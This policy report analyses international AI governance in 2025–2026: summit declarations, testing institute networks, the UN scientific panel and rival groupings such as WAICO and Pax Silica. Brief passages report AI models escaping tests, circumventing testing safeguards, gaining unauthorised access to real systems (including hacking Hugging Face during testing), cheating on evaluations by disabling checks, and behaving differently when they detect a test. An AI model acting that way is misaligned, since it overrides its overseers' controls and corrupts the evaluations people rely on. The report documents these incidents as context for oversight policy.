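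The G7 returned to specific harms at its June 2026 summit in Évian, France. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They wanted coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, and had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies.

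But the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting process, through which companies describe how they follow the 2023 code. The process had been updated only the month before, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, so the G7 had not abandoned it, but the leaders apparently did not think it important enough to mention. Their child safety measures were easier for Washington to accept than general rules for frontier models, since few politicians in any country oppose protecting children.

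### Safety returns without the leading powers

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued a joint appeal to governments and companies in response to AI models escaping from tests that summer. The appeal, published as the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cited systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. When earlier declarations in the series were written, there were no such events to cite. At Bletchley, governments had warned mostly about what future models might do.

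The leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds. Such thresholds had been missing from declarations since Seoul, and the leaders did not define them. They did not say who would make the testing mandatory or promise to legislate it themselves.

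At its launch the call had 22 signatories, according to the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Many were European, but Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the list, and only five of the ten members of the testing-institute network had signed.

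Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. The absence of the United States and China matters most because most developers of frontier models are American or Chinese. A government with no such developers can ask for mandatory testing without worrying that its own companies will bear the cost.

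Not signing doesn't necessarily mean opposing the idea, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions about France. This proved right in the following weeks, when France hosted its own declaration in November, and Britain and Japan were among the countries later listed as signing it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in the week of the Finnish–Norwegian call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

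The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thought the call did not go far enough. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called the proposed institution an excellent first step but asked for binding oversight. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement including both China and the United States. Investing in this hardware is the right priority if the aim is to restrain the companies furthest ahead, since 20 other countries cannot inspect an American or Chinese data centre without permission.

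The two absent powers also responded to the incidents, agreeing in the same month to set up their own channel for communicating about AI incidents. At home, the Trump administration preferred to rely on companies. After a White House meeting at the end of September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Washington and the signatories of the September call disagreed about whether anyone outside the companies should be able to require a test.

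### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron got some of those companies to sign an international declaration on 9 November. About 50 people joined the discussions, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

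The number of signatories differs between the Canadian and Dutch governments' lists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The declaration was open to further endorsements, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI. Neither list includes the EU, although three of its member states signed.

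Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format that allows comparison. They also promised to share information and early warnings about serious incidents, but left open whether this requires a new mechanism. Governments promised confidential channels for employees to report dangers without retaliation.

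The developers' most useful promise is to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Some of the summer's incidents involved models that their developers were still training or testing, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered them. But a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people run. On those copies, the signatories only acknowledged the danger of users removing a model's safeguards.

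The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could sign this without changing anything.

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force. It sets no common limits on risk, so the signatories have not agreed what a model would have to do before its developer must stop. It also sets no deadline for any of its promises. On both points it is weaker than the company commitments made in Seoul, which had a deadline and required each company to set its own limits. Google and Meta signed in Seoul, so the newer text also covers fewer of the largest American developers.

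The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says little about checking compliance. The Élysée and Dutch versions list verification among urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word. None of the versions explains who would verify what, so the Paris Call does little to solve the race problem.

A week later the United States joined nine other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports the signing, which showed that the United States was willing to sign international texts on AI that suited it. Britain and Japan also signed, and both are on the Dutch list for the Paris Call, so these American allies evidently did not think they had to choose between the two.

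### Hosts, elections and trade

The change of government in Washington explains much of the turn away from safety in 2025. The Biden administration had led much of the earlier work, and the G7 code drew heavily on promises that companies had made to the Biden White House. Kraus considers the Trump administration's influence the main cause of the shift, but also shows that the shift had started earlier.

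France is his best example. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models. The French company Mistral had just become a serious AI developer, and Cédric O, a co-founder and former digital minister, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. France also began planning its 2025 summit before the American election. Macron had supported technology companies for years and needed no encouragement from Trump to use the summit to attract investment.

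Other hosts had their own priorities. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said shortly before the 2025 G7 summit that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. India wanted developing countries to gain access to AI, a goal many governments care about more than safety. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

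Trade conflict could have added to these pressures. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm their relations with Trump may have hesitated to promote AI policies he disliked. This is plausible for the 2025 G7 summit, whose Canadian hosts faced both American tariffs and talk of annexation. But Kraus is inferring the leaders' motives, and Canada's government already wanted to talk about growth.

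The events of autumn 2026 are evidence against trade disputes being a main cause. Canada, Germany and the president of the European Commission signed a call for mandatory testing of AI models, most of which are American, despite the July tariffs and the Section 301 investigation of the EU. Tariff pressure might have more effect if these governments tried to make testing law, because American companies would then have to comply.

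Trade conflict also poorly explains China's choices. China signed the Paris statement in February 2025, a week after Trump's new 10% tariff on Chinese goods took effect, and signed in New Delhi after a year of much worse trade conflict. Its absence from the autumn texts may have more to do with who wrote them, since Beijing was by then building its own AI organisation. The Trump administration's record is more consistent. It signed in New Delhi and at both G7 summits, where nobody asked it to regulate frontier models, and did not sign when other governments wanted outside scrutiny of American developers.

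## Testing institutes and scientific panels under political strain

The Trump administration did not sign the declarations that called for outside scrutiny of American AI developers, but it has stayed in an international network of government institutes that test AI models. Testers can compare methods without waiting for their leaders to agree about regulation, so technical work might continue when summit diplomacy goes badly. It might also continue because it requires so little from governments.

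### The testing network since 2024

The network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024 and started work that November. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China.

Nine of the ten met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States sent representatives even though it was imposing tariffs on Canada, the host.

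The members also run tests together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint test of AI agents, systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes wanted to examine both an agent's result and how it got there. For example, an agent might pay the right supplier but send a customer's bank details to a stranger along the way.

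The exercise produced lessons about testing rather than a ranking of models, so it doesn't show which agents are the most dangerous. The United States is missing from the Australian list of participants, but later events don't support reading its absence as an early sign of American disengagement.

In December 2025 the United States hosted the network's meeting in San Diego, where the network dropped "AI safety" from its name. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* says the network's mandate changed as well as its name.

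Then, in February 2026, the members published eight areas of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and report how uncertain the results are. They could not agree on whether every test should start from a theory of how the model might cause harm.

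The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, the same month the United States imposed tariffs on 60 trading partners. The network has therefore produced more as the trade conflict has worsened. It might have produced more in calmer times, since the document took 20 months and covers a fairly basic kind of test. But no member has left, and none appears to have withheld technical work in response to tariffs.

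### What the guidance covers and what it omits

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide to automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades a model's answers. It is for outside testers who use existing sets of questions, and it covers the process from choosing a test to checking the results for errors.

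Much of the guidance concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester who words a question poorly may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers therefore try different instructions and settings, but if they do this on the questions that produce the final score, they can overestimate the model's abilities. The guidance suggests splitting the questions into separate groups. With 100 questions, a tester might use 3 to explore, 75 to adjust the instructions and the remaining 22 for the score.

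The guidance also warns that models can cheat on tests, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check they are failing. Some behave differently when they detect a test. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the members acknowledge that nobody can yet measure this reliably.

The guidance's omissions matter more for safety. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, or how to interpret the results. It also sets no thresholds for stopping a release. Two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree on whether to allow the model.

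In the month the network completed this document, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them before release. Tests of agents and of behavioural tendencies are the most relevant to such incidents. In the members' defence, this was their first guidance, and it refers readers to other work on agents. They plan to concentrate on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

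Some members have gone slightly further on their own. The French institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. This is close to asking for a threshold, though it leaves the choice to whoever commissioned the test. The Canadian institute wants testers to publish their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack.

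### New names in London and Washington

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute did so in February, and the American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Beijing would be unlikely to join a network that a leading member describes this way.

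The technical work is much less political than that language. Nothing in the eight areas of agreement is distinctively American, and one is that testers should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work in one language and fail in another.

CAISI has also gained access to more companies' models since its name changed. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The British and American institutes have written a joint paper on how to analyse test records. Britain's institute still studies AI systems' hacking abilities and houses the secretariat of an international report on AI risks.

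The institutes' names changed more than their testing did. The clearest loss was the British institute's work on bias, which belongs more to AI ethics than to AI safety. In the United States, the main change was to the institute's stated purpose, and nothing suggests that tariffs played a part.

CAISI's position within the US government is still weak. The June 2026 executive order on early access to frontier models put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing directly, and that it is unclear whether early access will be connected to CAISI's evaluations.

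### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the evidence, which led to the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that Britain commissioned it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had the final say over the content.

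The experts found that AI was improving faster than many of them had expected, and that methods for managing the risks were getting better but still inadequate. China backed the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first, did not.

The experts produced the report and reached an uncomfortable conclusion without American support, though its absence makes the findings easier for Washington to ignore. The trade dispute explains neither country's choice well. The American refusal fits the administration's general dislike of global AI governance, and China gave its support after a year of severe trade conflict.

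### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task but support from a wider range of countries. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three years from a list that the Secretary-General proposes. The members do not represent their governments.

The UN General Assembly set the terms for its scientific panel on AI without a vote in August 2025, but the appointments in February 2026 were more contentious. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Even so, the panel includes two members from the United States, as many as from China.

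Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China hosted 15%, and all other countries hosted 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Companies produced 91% of all these models.

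China's share of the notable models, about a third, was more than twice its 15% share of the computing power. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, but the figures also count clusters by location, so China's share leaves out restricted chips that Chinese companies have rented in other countries. Some clusters may also be missing because they aren't publicly known. The 15% is therefore probably a low estimate of the computing power Chinese companies can use, though correcting it would not erase the large American lead.

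This concentration affects international testing. The panel notes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers set their own thresholds for restricting dangerous models. Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A testing network that includes the United States can at least work with the government that has the most influence over these companies. That gives the other nine members a good reason to tolerate Washington's language about American values.

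### Why the panel made no recommendations

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The question came just after the United States restored access to the Anthropic models it had forced off the market in June. Bengio answered that policy recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. Ressa said that avoiding recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

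The chairs had little choice, since the panel's mandate is to produce reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. They also had to get scientists from 37 countries to agree on a text within a few months. Ressa described the result as the minimum they could all accept, and thought it "alarming enough".

In practice, evidence is not always easy to separate from advice. The panel writes that wider access to computing power would make other countries less dependent, and so reduce the coercive power of a state that can withdraw access. This is a claim about cause and effect, but a government that buys American chips would reasonably take it as advice. Bengio has also been more direct when speaking for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September, he said that AI agents had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways" and urged the Council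 to act. It is sensible for him to keep his own views separate from his work as chair, but a government that dislikes the panel's findings could use the speech to argue that he had already made up his mind.

### How independent is the panel?

States argued over the independence of the UN's AI panel before it was created. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. States disagreed much less about protecting the panel from big technology companies.

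Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that neither kind of independence is secure. Governments appoint the members, and the secretariat sits inside a UN office with its own policy aims. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry) but does not say how much they gave or on what conditions. It has not published declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues also criticize the report for hiding disagreements among the members and relying heavily on evidence from AI developers, although the panel itself warns about developers assessing their own products.

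They caution that none of this proves improper influence. The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help draft the report answer to the panel on matters of substance. But these safeguards depend on trust, and publishing the members' interests and the donors' conditions would take little effort. The World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency already publish their experts' declarations of interests.

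The criticism about developers' evidence is harder to act on. Companies have by far the best access to their own models, so a panel that refused their data would know less about frontier AI. The panel could say more clearly which findings rest on that data, and independent testing institutes could gradually replace some of it with their own results.

### Does a low profile protect technical work?

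| Body | Role of governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Run the institutes | Member | Not a member |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers; the experts control the text | Declined to back the 2026 edition | Backed it |
| UN scientific panel | Appoint the members | Voted against the appointments | Voted in favour |

None of the three has the support of both leading powers. The United States has stayed only in the network, the least political of them. This suggests that technical bodies can keep difficult governments involved by avoiding questions such as which models are too dangerous to release. If the network had tried to set a threshold in San Diego, it might well have lost the United States, its most important member.

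But the UN panel's mandate also ruled out prescribing policy, and the United States voted against the appointments anyway. The Trump administration may care more about who controls a body than about how political it is. The United States has one vote among 193 at the UN, while in the network it works with nine partners, most of them allies, and the network's guidance builds mainly on a NIST draft.

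The opposite worry is that a body can stay so far out of politics that nobody has to listen to it. The network's members have agreed on how to measure a model's abilities, but they have not promised to run any particular test or to act on the results. This arrangement would suit a government that wanted to look serious about AI safety without restricting its companies.

Technical agreements can gain influence later if a body with legal power adopts them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real conditions, and the network's guidance explains how to meet standards of this kind. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers who break the rules. When judging whether an American company has tested its model properly, the Commission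 could use methods that American officials helped write.

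## The United Nations and the rival groupings around it

The testing network works without China, and the UN appointed its scientific panel over American objections. A government that dislikes an international body can also found its own, as the United States and China both did in the year to July 2026. The United States started Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains behind AI, and China started the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The two groups now compete for attention with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every state.

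Dividing international work in this way could harm AI safety even if all the organizations involved remain active. Rules that one camp agrees on do not apply to developers in the other, and each camp may see the other's safety standards as a way to win customers. Many governments also have only a few officials who understand AI, and those officials cannot attend every meeting.

### The Global Dialogue and American opposition

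The Global Dialogue grew out of a September 2024 report in which a UN advisory body called for regular policy talks to work towards a shared framework for governing AI. Its mandate covers the safety of AI systems, the lack of AI capacity in developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. States can discuss these topics at the Dialogue, but they do not negotiate rules there.

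The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but a month later it attacked the idea of global AI governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". No other country took this position. The United States then stayed away from the launch.

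The administration's reasons had little to do with tariffs. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had said that international bodies favour burdensome regulation and that Chinese influence over them is growing. The administration would rather set the world's standards by exporting American technology.

At the same debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. The controls gave Beijing a grievance that many developing countries could share. China also gives up little by supporting global governance as long as the UN has no power to bind it.

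### The first session in Geneva

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States attended, but only at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. American participation was an improvement on the country's absence from the launch, but it did not amount to an offer to negotiate.

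Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline. He also warned against a race to the bottom, in which countries keep loosening their rules to attract companies or match rivals. The warning was slightly awkward, because three weeks earlier the European Parliament had approved the delay to the EU's own rules for high-risk AI.

Six months of UN consultations on AI drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments preferred capacity-building (helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use AI), while most other groups put safety first. The people who write to the UN about AI are not a random sample, so the result is better evidence of governments' views than of the public's.

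Governments may still think safety is important despite this ranking. Some capacity-building is safety work, because a country without trained staff or computing power cannot test a model or investigate an incident. But most of it is not, and a government that gets a data centre may use it entirely for other things. The ranking also suggests that ending the trade conflict would leave an obstacle in place, because most governments would still want AI before they wanted limits on it.

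The session produced no binding decisions. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a closed discussion later that month, in which several policy experts saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

That session could still influence what governments decide. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke explains that summaries of both sessions will inform consultations among governments and then a review of the Global Digital Compact, probably between October 2027 and August 2028. States could then turn the Dialogue into a negotiation or even start work on a treaty, but they could also shut it down. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks this route to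 a decision sets the Dialogue apart from the AI summits.

A more modest plan is to coordinate existing efforts. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect smaller coalitions without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other governments can read. These measures wouldn't restrain frontier developers, but governments can't easily warn each other about an incident if they disagree about what counts as one, which is a problem with the US–China incident channel.

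### A global framework within a year

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He also wanted countries to be more open about both near misses and serious incidents.

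The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. This proposal goes well beyond the Dialogue's mandate and resembles the Finnish–Norwegian call of September, except that Guterres set a deadline and addressed all 193 member states.

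States are unlikely to meet the deadline. They took 11 months just to settle the terms of the Dialogue and the scientific panel, which have no power over anyone. The Dialogue will meet only once before the deadline, and the review that could give it more authority may not have finished, or even started, by then. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. In Shenzhen, four days before the speech, Trump had also rejected global AI regulation.

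Even the Barbados summit was only partly about safety. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, also included an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. One proposal was for regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share.

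### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva session ended. It is an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system, although its agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

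The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that by November China had ratified the agreement and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

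WAICO's members have promised each other very little. Some people in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but that criticism is less convincing because about a third of the original signatories were African.

The most concrete offer came from China. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi pledged 5,000 training places in AI for developing countries over five years. If China divided them evenly among the 134 countries in Oweke's old bloc, each would get about seven places a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not close the gap in computing power.

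The foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in developing countries. These are the priorities governments gave the UN before Geneva, so WAICO may be popular without doing anything about frontier AI. But it is very new, and its members could still add safety work.

### Pax Silica

The State Department runs Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, two months after China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Its members want to depend less on risky suppliers of minerals, chips, energy and equipment for AI. Seven countries signed the non-binding founding declaration. Ten more participants, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined around a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August.

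The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly about trade. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to overcapacity and dumping, and give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and chips to frontier models. They call trustworthy AI systems essential to their security but do not say how to test whether a system is trustworthy.

At the June summit, 35 countries and regions also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which they support "pro-innovation regulation" and hope to export AI technology together. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The statement mentions "secure and trusted" AI but contains no safety commitments.

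Trade conflict explains Pax Silica better than it explains the American attitude to the UN. The declaration's complaints about overcapacity and dependence also appear in the dispute with China, and its timing is consistent with that explanation. But membership has not protected US partners from American tariffs. India, Japan and South Korea signed a further Pax Silica text on 15 November 2026, and ten days later USTR announced findings of excess capacity against all three.

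### Nine governments or ten?

That further text was the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, and early reports disagreed about who had signed it. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) ("Nine countries sign agreement to protect AI technologies from China") relayed a Financial Times story that listed the United States and eight partners. But according to the State Department's release, which Targeted News Service reproduces in part, "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants" signed. The list of eight partners omitted Singapore. The other signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

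Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The headline's mention of China is also an interpretation, though a reasonable one. The declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, but it does cover economic coercion and non-market practices.

The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies that a hostile state could steal or buy, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. They also proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). One would deal with security and resilience and another with "pro-innovation" policy, but none would test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

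In March the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that the government had committed or spent.

### How much of this is safety work?

| Grouping | Size | United States | China | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | Attended at working level | Supports it | One of four themes in Geneva; no tests or rules |
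| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Not a member | Founder | Safety is a stated aim; no specific commitments |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Founder | Not a member | Trustworthy AI in general terms; no testing |
| AI opportunity statement | 35 countries and regions | Signed | Did not sign | None beyond support for "secure and trusted" AI |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 countries | Signed | Did not sign | Protection of technology against theft; no testing of models |

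Protecting models against theft helps safety somewhat, because whoever steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some of Pax Silica's supply-chain projects might also become useful for safety later. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, that would speed up shipments of chips and other AI goods from approved companies. The United Arab Emirates went further and proposed a platform that would show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*).

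The Emirates presumably hope that Washington will sell them more chips if they can prove the chips do not end up in China. Tracking chips could also help enforce a safety agreement, but China would have little reason to trust a system that the United States had designed to enforce export controls.

China's closest equivalent to the testing network is an initiative, separate from WAICO, that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched in July at a UN summit in Geneva. The academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Two groups are now trying to build common ways to test AI.

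### Why access can matter more than safety rules

For most governments, a frontier safety rule would apply to foreign companies, mainly American and Chinese ones. It might protect their citizens, but they have few ways to enforce it and no developers of their own whose conduct they could restrict in exchange. Access to chips and models affects them more immediately, because it determines whether their hospitals and tax offices can use AI.

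China offers these countries cheap models with published weights. Users can run them on their own computers, so no supplier can switch them off. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that this offer became more attractive after Washington abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

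Pax Silica has not given them that assurance. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before Washington issued its November chip rule, yet the rule still requires companies in Singapore to obtain licences. Companies in Brazil and Indonesia, which helped found WAICO, face the same requirement, so on this point loyalty to Washington brought Singapore no visible advantage over either country.

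The Chinese offer has drawbacks too. Many of the officials Capelouto met in Geneva were wary of models that favour Beijing's views on sensitive subjects and whose developers had not disclosed the training data. A US State Department spokesperson warned that Chinese partnerships end in dependence on Chinese infrastructure and standards. The warning is self-interested but describes a real risk, which American suppliers also pose.

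Many states are avoiding taking sides. Cameroon is a founding member of WAICO but is testing a model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. In Tanzania, where Chinese firms built the national fibre network, the government's technology commission is developing a system that startups could build on with either Chinese or American models. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, then signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for mandatory testing in September.

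States with strong technology industries might do more than hedge. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that South Korea, Singapore and India could act as brokers between the two powers. Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily verify the other's claims about its AI systems, so a third country with respected auditors could certify them for both. But the auditor would need the trust of both sides, and all three countries have now signed a declaration that China's state-run Science and Technology Daily attacked as an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Singapore may still have the best chance, since it belongs to the testing network and seems fairly comfortable using Chinese models.

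### Do competing forums weaken safety rules?

Oweke worries that, without a credible central body, powers will compete to spread their own rules and the gaps between those rules will let AI companies escape responsibility. More than 80 countries are already working on AI strategies or laws with different aims. A government under pressure from its companies could join whichever group has the weakest requirements and still say that it is cooperating on AI.

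So far, there is little sign that states are using the weaker groups to escape the stronger ones. WAICO and Pax Silica do not compete with the UN by offering laxer safety rules, because none of the three has binding safety rules. Joining one of them also hasn't stopped states from signing more demanding texts. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the call for mandatory testing. The danger would grow if one group adopted rules that burdened its members, since they would then have a reason to leave for another.

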